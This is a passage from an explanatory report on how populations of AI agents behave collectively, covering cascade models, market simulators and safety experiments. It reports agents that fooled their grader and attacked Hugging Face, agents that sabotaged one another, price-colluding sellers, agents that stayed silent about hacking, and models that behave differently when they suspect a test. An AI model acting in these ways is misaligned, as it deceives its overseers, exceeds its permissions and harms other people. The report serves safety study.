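We cannot tell how much the group changed its members' behaviour, because nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks without the message board. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers may only have given them an excuse. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and warns that the model may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model.

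The evidence therefore best supports the explanation that similar agents pursued compatible goals and reacted to shared discoveries. Group norms probably affected some decisions, but the evidence for them is mostly individual episodes.

### Anthropic's experiments

Experiments can distinguish between some of these explanations, because researchers set each agent's information and goals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a series of such experiments, all with Claude models.

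| Experiment | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 projects; separate agents each searched an assigned part alone | With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the separate agents 21, but the group processed about four times as much text and searched more widely |
| Building a game | Groups of up to 80 agents shared code for 12 hours, with assigned roles, a chief executive or neither | All the games were poor, and the form of organisation made little difference |
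| Making free choices | Agents on the same model chose names, story titles or projects | 18 of 30 gave their version of the code the same name |
| Sharing a job queue | Agents competed for limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate | In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which 117 succeeded |
| Setting prices | Three to eight sellers with the same costs each tried to maximise profit | With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round; without one, they matched prices through public listings |
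| Spotting a liar | An agent made 10–15 decisions using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied | As the lying increased, Mythos 5 stayed about 85% accurate at choosing routes, while Sonnet models fell to 62% |
| Pooling facts | Four agents, each with some private facts, chose between two options | Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time and other models' groups 17–36%; a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right |
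| Following conflicting orders | Three agents had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language | Agents on every model sabotaged one another; 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, but most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 runs ended by force or not at all |

The two methods cost about the same per flaw found in the parts of the code that both covered. They found only 12 flaws in common, so the group's main advantage was that it looked in different places.

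In the game-building groups, some agents avoided conflict by barely working together. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files, and many of their changes clashed and were never used. Those running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly kept to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

The experiment with conflicting orders is the most useful comparison with the July agents. Its three agents were also copies of one model, yet they disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs to shut down one another's work. Sharing a model is therefore not enough to make agents cooperate. The July agents had compatible goals, because a trick that fooled the grader for one would have worked for others.

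The pricing experiment shows that agents can also coordinate without loyalty to a group, since each seller was told only to maximise its own profit. The fact-pooling experiment may help explain why the mistaken belief about the grader survived for days. Groups in that experiment tended to settle on what most members already thought, even when one member knew something that should have changed the decision.

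### Diffusion of responsibility

METR searched its records for agents that considered alerting a person to the hacking or cheating. It found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. One noticed exposed credentials but decided that reporting them was not its task.

In psychology, diffusion of responsibility is people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also act. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested whether agents behave similarly. It compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, using five Claude models. All the agents in a team ran on the same model and worked towards the same goals.

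In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The test group of 100 patients included 28 with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even with no false alarms, the average cost would be

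(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. With Mythos Preview, programs built by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than those built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 points for Opus 4.1 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers then checked whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. The table shows how many more cases each arrangement caught than an ordinary team, averaged across models. The last column compares runs in which agents were equally likely to test, notice and fix.

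| Arrangement | Extra cases caught, percentage points | After adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's work. Most of the benefit disappears in the last column, which suggests that the role worked by getting agents to check and repair the program. The document, in which the manager set out safety requirements before assigning work, seems instead to have made each agent more cautious. Using both was the most reliable remedy.

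Several obvious remedies did not reliably close the gap. The researchers had agents review one another's work, sometimes with instructions to look for safety problems. They also told every programmer it was personally responsible for safety, or required programmers to report concerns to the manager. The group chat helped somewhat with two models, but its average gain could have been due to chance.

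The gap differed in a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12–17 points for the other models. Diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's.

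The researchers chose tasks on which earlier work had found a gap, so the sizes of these gaps are not typical of all teamwork. The AI model that labelled the agents' behaviour had instructions to rely on quotations from the records, but it also had access to each run's outcome. That access could have made the link between behaviour and outcome look stronger than it was.

Diffusion of responsibility could explain why the July agents kept quiet, but not why they attacked. The teams in the experiment mostly neglected a danger, whereas the July agents helped create one. A safety lead chosen by the July agents might also have shared their aim of fooling the grader.

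### Would agents from different owners do the same?

This single incident shows that agents can form a large working organisation without anyone telling them to, but not how often this would happen. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of those that joined the organisation had impossible tasks. The company had also switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. In a test after the incident, its usual product instructions and software cut agents' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

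The incident is even weaker evidence of how agents with different owners would behave. The July agents came from one developer, mostly shared a model and had no reason to compete. Agents working for rival firms may have incompatible goals, as in Anthropic's sabotage experiment, or may profit from cooperating against their customers, as in its pricing experiment.

Anderson describes similar behaviour in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, where copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories. The July incident, however, also involved a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 19 July agents running on a third regained control of an internal system using material left by earlier agents. Cooperation can therefore extend beyond copies of one model, although all three models in the July incident came from OpenAI.

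## Predicting cascades: network models and early warning signals

Participation in the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face jumped in a single day. Researchers have two main ways to predict such jumps. They can measure how individual agents respond to one another and calculate what a population of them will do, or they can watch the whole population for signs that it is recovering more slowly from small disturbances.

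### Granovetter's crowd

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before she joins. The risk of arrest, one of the costs of joining, falls as more people riot, and at her threshold the benefits outweigh the costs.

Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would break a window and nobody would join her. Granovetter noted that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

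Let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(r) the share whose threshold is r or lower. Then

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing at the first point where F(r) = r. In the original crowd, each new rioter brings in exactly one more. That is a loop gain of 1, so a single gap was enough to stop the riot.

Knowing the average threshold doesn't help much in predicting a riot's size. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If their standard deviation is 12, the rule gives a riot of about four people, but if it is 13, everyone joins. An estimate of the standard deviation from a survey of 100 similar people would typically be off by almost 1, so it could not reliably distinguish the two crowds.

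### Watts's network

Most agents observe only a few others. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) gave each agent k contacts and assumed that it acts once a fraction φ of them have acted. He called an agent vulnerable if one active contact is enough to make it act. If φ is 0.18, agents with up to five contacts are vulnerable, because one in five is 20% but one in six is about 17%.

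A small disturbance can spread widely only if vulnerable agents are connected to one another. Let p(k) be the share of agents with k contacts, v(k) the share of those that are vulnerable, and z the average number of contacts. A random link is more likely to lead to an agent with many contacts, so it reaches one with k contacts with probability k × p(k)/z. If that agent is vulnerable, it can pass the disturbance on to its k − 1 other contacts. The gain is therefore

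g = sum over all k of k(k − 1) × v(k) × p(k) / z

and large cascades become possible when it exceeds 1, as with the reproduction number. For a large network with random links and φ = 0.18, the formula gives:

| Average number of contacts | Gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.91 |

A disturbance cannot spread far when agents have too few links, or when they have so many that one active contact is too small a fraction of their contacts to activate most agents.

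Large cascades are easier to anticipate at the sparse end of this range than at the dense end. At the sparse end, cascades come in all sizes, so some medium-sized ones are likely to occur before a very large one. At the dense end, almost every disturbance dies out immediately, but a rare one spreads through the whole network. In one set of simulations, Watts disturbed networks of 1,000 agents with about six contacts each. (This is slightly above the formula's limit, which is exact only for infinitely large networks.) Only one of the 1,000 trials produced a large cascade, which reached almost every agent, so the system would have seemed stable to anyone who saw only the other 999.

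Watts also found that more varied thresholds made large cascades possible in more networks, because some agents then act early and set off others. But in Kohli's simulation of AI-managed savings, varying the agents' safety settings made sell-offs milder, because the agents all reacted to the same market. Variety can therefore limit or promote cascades, depending on whether agents respond to a common signal or to their neighbours.

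Cascades among language model agents seem to vary widely in size. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, recorded 1.5 million interactions in teams of 8 to 512 agents. They defined a cascade as all the delegation, revision and argument that followed from one agent's claim. Up to a limit, cascade sizes followed a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3. With an exponent of 2.5, cascades above a given size are about 32 times as common as cascades above ten times that size. The largest cascades became more frequent as teams grew. However, these were chains of work, some of it useful, so we cannot infer from their sizes how failures would spread.

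### Banks that share losses

Links between banks can spread a loss, but they also divide it. In *Contagion in Financial Networks*, Gai and Kapadia (2008) simulated 1,000 banks that each had 20% of their assets in loans to other banks, split equally among the borrowers. Each bank could absorb a loss of 4% of its assets. A bank with four borrowers fails if one of them defaults and repays nothing, because it loses 5% of its assets. A bank with eight borrowers loses 2.5% and survives, but a second default would make it fail.

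In 2008, Gai and Kapadia simulated the failure of one bank and counted the result as contagion if more than 5% of all banks defaulted. When banks had three or four borrowers on average, contagion broke out about 80% of the time. When they had more than eight, it broke out in at most five of 1,000 trials, but in each of those cases every bank failed. Denser links made contagion rarer because most banks could survive one borrower's default. They also made it spread further when it did occur, because a bank with many borrowers was more likely to face several defaults at once. In the version published by the Bank of England, Gai and Kapadia (2010) called such systems "robust-yet-fragile".

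The size of the shock matters too. Suppose ten banks can each absorb a loss of 4. If they share a loss of 30 equally, each loses 3 and all survive. If they share a loss of 50, each loses 5 and all fail. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, showed more generally that dense links stabilise a system against small shocks but spread large ones.

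Real banking networks are less regular than the simulated one, with a few very well-connected banks and many small ones. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) describes simulations in which this structure made the system sturdier when a random bank failed but more fragile when one of the best-connected banks did. In *Solvency distress contagion risk* (2021), however, Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson found that the sparse, uneven networks typical of real banks were particularly prone to contagion when banks' financial weakness could spread. Gai and Kapadia reviewed studies of actual loans between banks, which found limited scope for contagion in the United States and Britain and possibly more in Germany and the Netherlands.

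### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks in which each member relies on one member of the other. A member stops working if its partner fails or if it loses its connection to the main part of its own network. Each failure can therefore cut off others, whose partners then fail too.

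Suppose each member of a network has four random links on average. If members of a single network fail at random, its connected core shrinks gradually and disappears once about 75% have failed. Two interdependent networks collapse once about 39% of the members of one have failed. At that point, the share of members still working drops from about 31% to almost none. Engineers tracking the number of working members would see a moderate decline and then a sudden collapse.

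A few hubs with many links protect a single network against random failures, but they make interdependent networks more likely to collapse, because a hub may rely on a poorly connected node in another network. AI agents already depend on cloud services. If operators also rely on agents to repair those services, as some engineers propose, the agents and the services will depend on each other.

### Measuring the agents instead of assuming their thresholds

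Granovetter and Watts had to make assumptions about how people respond to one another. But researchers can measure how a language model agent responds by describing a situation to it and asking the same question hundreds of times. Baumann and Starnini (2026) did this in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, with agents deciding whether to share a post on social media.

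The agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model. Each agent was prompted to act as a user who tries to maximise engagement, shown a post, and told that m of the k accounts it followed supported the post. The agent answered yes or no. It had no memory and was asked again whenever another of its contacts shared the post. The four posts argued that migration must be limited, that migration must be stopped, that the police should be defunded, and that everybody should have the right to own a gun.

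The researchers estimated f(m,k), the chance of a yes, by asking 200 times for each combination of m and k. They covered 147 values of k between 1 and 155, which took about two million queries per post.

An agent's decision to share a post depended on how many contacts it had, even when the same fraction of them had shared it. If 2 of 10 contacts had shared the post, the agent's chance of sharing it was at most 1%. If 20 of 100 had, the chance was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once six or seven of them (about 30%) had shared, while agents with 152 contacts needed 12 to 18 (about 10%). The agents' threshold for sharing was therefore neither a fixed fraction of contacts, as in Watts's model, nor a fixed number.

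### From one agent's answers to a cascade

Because an agent gets a new chance to share each time another contact does, the chance that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

F(m,k) = 1 − [1 − f(1,k)] × [1 − f(2,k)] × … × [1 − f(m,k)]

For example, if an agent's chances of sharing at its first three exposures are 10%, 20% and 50%, the probability that it has shared by the third is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 64%.

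Baumann and Starnini then looked for an equilibrium similar to Granovetter's. If each of an agent's contacts has shared the post with probability q, the formula gives the probability that the agent shares it too. The cascade stops at the lowest q for which the formula returns the same q. As the number of agents who start with the post increases, that lowest solution may suddenly disappear, and the cascade jumps to a much higher one.

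The table shows the share of agents that must start with a post for it to reach at least half the population, as predicted from the measured answers.

| Post | Chance of a yes when 1 of 3 contacts has shared | Random links, average 2 | Random links, average 5 | Network with hubs, average about 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 20% | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Stop migration | 2% | more than 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
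| Defund the police | 23% | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Right to own a gun | 82% | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

To check the predictions, the researchers ran populations of 1,000 agents on all three kinds of network, with 100 runs for each starting share. On the denser random network, the tipping points of the four posts ranged from 5.9% to 20.6%, very close to the prediction. On the network with hubs, they ranged from 5.6% to 14.7%, slightly above the prediction.

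The gun post behaved differently on the sparse network because most agents there have few contacts, and one sharer was often enough to persuade them. By Watts's formula, its gain was 0.79, compared with 0.03–0.33 for the other posts. A gain of 0.79 is too low for a single sharer to start a cascade, but it amplifies a small group of sharers enough for some agents to see two or more sharers. The model predicted that the post's reach would jump to about 73% of the population once 1.6% started with it.

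### Why the fraction alone gives the wrong answer

Baumann and Starnini also tried to predict the cascades from only the fraction of contacts that had shared, ignoring the number of contacts. They averaged the measured answers into one curve. On the network with hubs, this curve put every post's tipping point at or below 1% of agents starting with it, while the full measurements put the tipping points at 4–13%. Agents with ten or more contacts made up 11% of that population but 94% of the weight in the average, because the average counted each number of contacts equally. The curve therefore made ordinary agents as easy to persuade as hubs.

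On the sparse network, the same method made the opposite error for the gun post. The method estimated a 45% chance of sharing when one of three contacts had shared, compared with the measured 82%, and failed to predict the large cascade. Weighting the average by the frequency of each number of contacts reduced the typical error but did not eliminate it.

Measuring agents in one large group worked no better. The researchers gave every agent the answers of an agent with 155 contacts. When they matched the fraction of contacts that had shared, every post took off from a starting share of 0.5%, but when they matched the number, no post spread much beyond the agents that started with it. Operators therefore cannot assume that results from testing agents in a group of one size hold for agents that see more or fewer others.

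The predictions matched the simulations partly because each agent knew only the post, m and k, and measurements of all three therefore described it completely. It is more informative that the predictions failed badly without k. The study also covers only one model, one prompt and four posts, on artificial networks in which an agent's contacts are rarely linked to one another. An agent with a memory might respond differently to a fifth request than to a first. OpenAI's agents in July kept notes and read detailed messages from one another, so the number of others who had joined the attack would not have been enough to predict what they would do.

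Predictions are also least reliable near a tipping point, where the loop greatly amplifies any error in the measured answers.

### Slower recovery as a warning

Someone who can't question the agents may still be able to monitor the system as a whole. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) compares a stable system to a ball at the bottom of a well. As the system approaches a tipping point, the well flattens and the ball takes longer to roll back after a push, an effect researchers call critical slowing down.

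Let x be the distance from the normal state, α the share of it that remains one step later, and ε a random disturbance with variance σ²:

x(t+1) = α × x(t) + ε(t)

Here α plays the same role as loop gain. It is also the autocorrelation, or the correlation between each value and the next, so an observer can estimate it from past data. If the variance V is steady, then V = α²V + σ², which gives

V = σ²/(1 − α²)

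At α = 0.5 the variance is 1.33σ², and at α = 0.95 it is 10.3σ². Both autocorrelation and variance should therefore rise as α approaches 1.

The shared-stock game described earlier shows how this could work. If a fixed share c of the agents hold back, small disturbances to the stock shrink each round to α = 2 − 1.5c times their previous size.

| Agents that hold back | α | Rounds for a disturbance to halve | Variance |
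|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.3σ² |
| 90% | 0.65 | 1.6 | 1.7σ² |
| 80% | 0.80 | 3.1 | 2.8σ² |
| 70% | 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3σ² |

When restraint falls from 100% to 90%, the total harvest hardly changes, but disturbances already last 60% longer. At two-thirds restraint, α, the fraction of a disturbance that remains after one time step, reaches 1 and the stock can no longer recover. Detecting this slowdown in recovery takes a lot of data. With 100 observations, an estimate of α near 0.5 is typically off by about 0.09, so a measured rise from 0.50 to 0.65 could easily be chance.

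### A lake that gave warning and systems that did not

Carpenter and colleagues tested the idea on a whole lake in an experiment published in 2011. Over three years they gradually added predatory fish, using a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

This is strong evidence that the signals can work, because the researchers caused the change themselves and had a comparison. Much other evidence comes from past collapses, which Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed can be misleading. They simulated systems that changed state purely by chance, without approaching a tipping point. Among the systems that changed, the usual signals appeared too often. A system that drifts out of its original state by chance tends to move in the same direction several times in a row, which looks like slow recovery.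 Researchers who study only collapses will therefore overestimate how well the signals work.

Even a good signal produces many false alarms if collapses are rare. Suppose a signal detects 80% of coming collapses and wrongly flags 10% of stable systems. If 10 of 1,000 systems are about to collapse, the signal raises 107 alarms, and only 8 are correct.

Early warning signals have often been disappointing outside controlled experiments. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023) questioned their use even for lakes. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) found that hive temperature gave no useful warning of collapse in honey bee colonies.

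Guttal and colleagues (2016) found mixed evidence in major American and European share indices. Variance rose before large crashes, but autocorrelation showed no sign of slower recovery. This is consistent with the formula for V, because variance also rises when outside disturbances grow. If σ doubles while α stays at 0.5, the variance quadruples, just as it would if α alone rose to 0.9. Guttal and colleagues concluded that growing shocks probably caused the crashes, and that markets need not have been close to a tipping point. Rising variance may still be a useful warning for investors, but it does not show that traders have become more sensitive to one another.

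A cascade triggered by a sudden shock may give no warning. The overloaded server in the earlier example answered every request until a one-second fault started its retry loop. Because the loop was inactive before the fault, the server's recovery from small disturbances would have looked normal. Similarly, many of OpenAI's agents joined the attack after one of them shared a method that worked. Watching for slower recovery is most useful when a system approaches its limit gradually and small disturbances already start the dangerous loop.

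### Tests on AI agents

Researchers have barely begun to test these signals on AI agents. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated communities of 25 GPT-4o agents and used prompts to strengthen or remove particular values. The agents worked in three shared factories, needed about one unit of resources a day to survive, and could message, help or attack one another.

The community's average population over time shifted sharply when about 25% of agents lacked benevolence, or when about 75% had a strong desire for power. Zhang and colleagues also measured an autocorrelation of 0.985 in one condition and 0.958 in communities without respect for tradition. By the formula above, the same disturbances would produce almost three times as much variance at the higher autocorrelation.

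To serve as an early warning, autocorrelation would have to rise within a community before it collapsed and stay low in communities that survived. A difference between two kinds of community does not show this. A steady fall in population also raises autocorrelation, whether or not the community is near a tipping point. Simulated agents allow a stricter test, because researchers can run the same community hundreds of times and count the runs that survive as well as those that collapse.

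## Testing agent populations in simulation before release

Central banks want to study AI agents in simulated markets, where researchers can change one feature at a time, unlike in a real market. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, launched Project Logos with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Two BIS innovation centres, one in London and one serving the euro area, are taking part.

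### What Project Logos will measure

BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated financial market in which language model agents act as portfolio managers. Researchers will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules and study how the agents interpret information, divide their capital between investments and respond to constraints over time. The main concern is that firms relying on the same models will make the same trades, so the project will look for conditions that make decisions more or less correlated. The Bank of England had already told Parliament in April that it would test for herding that could deepen sell-offs, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

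The rule-based managers are a useful control. If they also sell together after a shock, the cause may be the shock or the market's design rather than the language models.

BIS's *Project Logos* poster adds the aims of studying how stress amplifies the agents' reactions and exploring interventions that shape their behaviour. It names no interventions, so we don't know whether the project will test trading pauses, different instructions or a mix of models. The planned outputs are a working prototype and a report. BIS's launch material contains no results and does not give the number of agents or the models they will run on.

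### How a simulated market works

The market that Ross and colleagues built for their study of shared false information is a small example of the same kind of simulator.

1. The environment is a market for one asset. The researchers set its true value, and a market maker quotes buying and selling prices 0.5% apart.
2. The agents are language model traders and random traders. A language model trader sees current and recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and an imperfect estimate of the true value. It then chooses to buy, sell or hold, and how many units to trade.
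3. The schedule has 100 rounds. In each round all the agents see the market and place their orders, and then the price moves.
4. The shocks are two sudden changes in the true value, from 100 to 120 in round 33 and from 120 to 90 in round 66.
5. The researchers run each version three or five times with different random numbers. Between versions, they change the model or the share of language model traders.
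6. The outcome measures are the average distance between the price and the true value, and the size of price swings.

With N agents, the price follows the rule

new price = old price + δ × (units bought − units sold) / N

where δ is the market's sensitivity to trading. If δ is 0.1 and 20 agents together buy 200 more units than they sell, the price rises by 1.

When the agents had accurate information, those that reacted more strongly to a wrong price kept the market price closer to the asset's true value. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite agents bought about 1.51 more units for each point the asset was underpriced, and the market price was off by an average of 1.33 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents bought 1.15 more units per point, and the price was off by an average of 2.10 points.

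### A marketplace and a social network

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, released in November 2025, simulates shopping by having customers' agents search for a restaurant or a contractor, exchange messages with businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, counted an order as successful only if it met all of the customer's requirements. They calculated the customer's gain from a successful order as its value minus its price, and compared the total gain with the highest possible.

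Agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to that maximum when the search tool gave them the three best matches. They did worse with an ordinary search tool, and worse still with longer lists of results. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Even in the least biased case, they took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. In a real market, this habit would reward businesses for answering quickly instead of improving their prices or products. The simulated businesses could not adapt, so the experiment does not show how competition on speed would develop.

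Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *OASIS*, a much larger simulator of social media, and connected up to a million agents through a recommendation system that chose which posts each agent saw. They compared smaller simulations with 198 real cases of a post spreading on Twitter. The simulated posts reached about the right number of users, but their chains of reposts were too short, and the overall error was around 30%. The agents also followed an early dislike of a comment more readily than people did.

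| | Project Logos | Magentic Marketplace | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | not announced | 100 customers and 300 businesses | up to 1 million agents |
| Cost | not announced | not reported | up to a week on 24 A100 processors for the largest run |
| Main finding | none published yet | agents favour the first offer, and more search results lead to worse choices | false stories prompted more posts than true ones |

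At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, the largest OASIS run would have cost at most about $8,000. It was affordable partly because most agents did very little. Nearly all of them had a 1% chance of becoming active in each of 60 steps, so the average agent was active 0.6 times and about 55% never were. In *AgentSociety*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead used fewer, more active agents, with just over 10,000 that each had about 500 interactions per simulated day. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each agent's behaviour.

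Simulations with too few agents can miss problems that appear in larger populations. When Yang and colleagues showed agents false posts, they found no herding among 100 agents but clear herding among 10,000.

### When the set-up decides the outcome

A few words in a prompt can affect a simulation's results more than anything the researchers meant to study. *Shifting Power* (Vidler and Walsh, 2025) simulates the Australian government bond market with a model called TRIBE, in which clients trade with market makers for up to 1,500 steps. In two versions, GPT-4o mini decides whether each available client wants to trade.

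| How clients decide | Average survival of agents, in steps | Share of clients' assets traded |
|---|---|---|
| By chance, without a language model | 1,136 | 90% |
| Language model, with wording that suggests reluctance to trade | 27 | 0% |
| Language model, with wording about timing | 365 | 7% |

All trade stopped when the prompt expressed even a slight aversion to trading. The version whose prompt included wording about timing is more worrying for anyone who tests a simulator by checking its averages. Clients were available to trade about 23% of the time, close to the 20% in the version without a language model. But within short periods the share of clients who agreed to trade swung between 0% and 100%, and runs of refusals left the market makers without customers.

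Starting conditions can have a similar effect. Ross and colleagues gave their agents identical portfolios, so the agents ran out of cash or stock at similar times and then reacted alike. The researchers identify this as the main source of the behaviour shared by agents running on different models. A tester could easily attribute that behaviour to similarities between the models themselves. In Logos, a tester could detect this mistake by starting the rule-based managers with the same portfolios.

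In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) argue that researchers too often treat believable conversation as evidence of a realistic society. An agent can sound like a cautious investor and still make decisions in ways no investor does. They also point out that memory limits, the order in which agents act and the rules of the environment can determine a simulation's result.

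Their criticism concerns simulations in which AI agents stand in for people. Part of it doesn't apply to Logos, because the central banks want to study language model agents themselves. However, Logos still has to represent other traders, clients and market rules realistically, and firms may give their own agents very different instructions.

### Agents that recognise a test

Agents may behave differently if they realise that the market is simulated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models as they read prompts from tests and from ordinary use. Given a model's activity on one prompt of each kind, a simple statistical method could pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time for every model.

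A model can notice this difference without acting on it. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. In hazardous tasks where the models' reasoning was visible, they appeared to suspect a test in 19% of cases when they gave a single response and 6% when they acted repeatedly and saw the results. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, behaved unsafely in 24% of cases when it appeared to suspect a test and 39% when it did not.

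If such a model suspected a test in 6% of runs, it would behave unsafely in about 38% of all runs instead of 39%, a negligible difference. If it always suspected a test, the rate would be 24%. These figures assume that suspicion causes the safer behaviour, but the model may have been more suspicious of the most obviously dangerous tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same anyway. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

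This error may not average out across a population, because copies of one model are likely to notice the same clues that they are being tested. Recognising a test can also make agents behave worse, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about their test's grader.

### Rare events and later changes

Five runs without a crash are weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a crash were 45% per run, all five would avoid one about 5% of the time. In 200 runs, the number in each TRIBE experiment, a crash with a one-in-1,000 chance per run would never appear 82% of the time. A tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. At a week each, 3,000 runs the size of the largest OASIS simulation would take 57 years if done one after another.

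Models that need less computation make it easier to test large populations. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) measures language models' trading decisions and feeds them into a market model to find how many agents it takes for their similarity to cause a crash. Testers can also create dangerous conditions deliberately instead of waiting for them to arise, but they have to think of the right conditions. In Ross and colleagues' market, the danger appeared only because the researchers chose to add false comments.

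Test results also apply only to the agents tested. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, cites a simulation in which changing the underlying model changed how the market behaved. Developers replace models often, and most of those in the Magentic experiments are already out of date. New participants can change a market too. The survey describes a learning program that posted messages on a simulated social network, learned to mislead a trader that followed public opinion, and raised its own profit by about 50%. Testers therefore need to repeat simulations when models or strategies change.

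### Ranking designs instead of forecasting outcomes

Many of these problems matter less if the aim is to choose between two designs. Suppose the true number of crashes is 10 a year under one trading rule and 5 under another, and a simulator doubles both. Its forecasts of 20 and 10 are badly wrong, but they still rank the better rule first. In general, the ranking is sure to be correct if the simulator's errors for the two designs differ by less than the true results do.

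The Magentic results support this reply. Shorter lists of search results were better with every model, but the harm from longer lists varied too much between models to forecast losses in a real market. The ranking of shorter lists over longer ones is therefore more credible than any single estimate of the harm.

Li and Tao argue that comparisons are not always safe, because an unrealistic feature may affect one design more than the other. Extending Ross and colleagues' price rule shows how this can happen. If agents buy λ units for each point of underpricing, every round multiplies the gap between price and true value by 1 − δλ. The table shows how far the price is from the true value five rounds after a 20-point shock, assuming the agents react as strongly as they did in the experiment and never run out of cash or stock.

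| Sensitivity of price to trading (δ) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (λ = 1.51) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (λ = 1.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.8 | 10.9 |
| 0.5 | less than 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | less than 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 65 | 4.0 |

The stronger reaction works better when δ is below about 0.75 and worse above it, because the agents then overshoot. At 1.5, the Gemini agents' corrections grow with every round. A simulator with a fixed δ would not show this reversal. Real markets become more sensitive to trading just when a test matters most, as the E-mini did when buyers disappeared during the Flash Crash. A ranking of designs is reliable only if it holds across the range of market conditions, prompts and models that the designs are likely to meet.

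### Google DeepMind's call for larger testbeds

On 11 June 2026, a week after the launch of Logos, Google DeepMind and several partners offered up to $10 million for research on how large groups of AI agents behave. In its announcement, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), Google DeepMind predicts that millions of agents from different organisations will soon interact, and acknowledges that researchers lack tools to predict, measure and monitor sudden changes in the agents' collective behaviour. The money is for outside researchers, and the announcement does not describe Google DeepMind running its own simulation of millions of agents.

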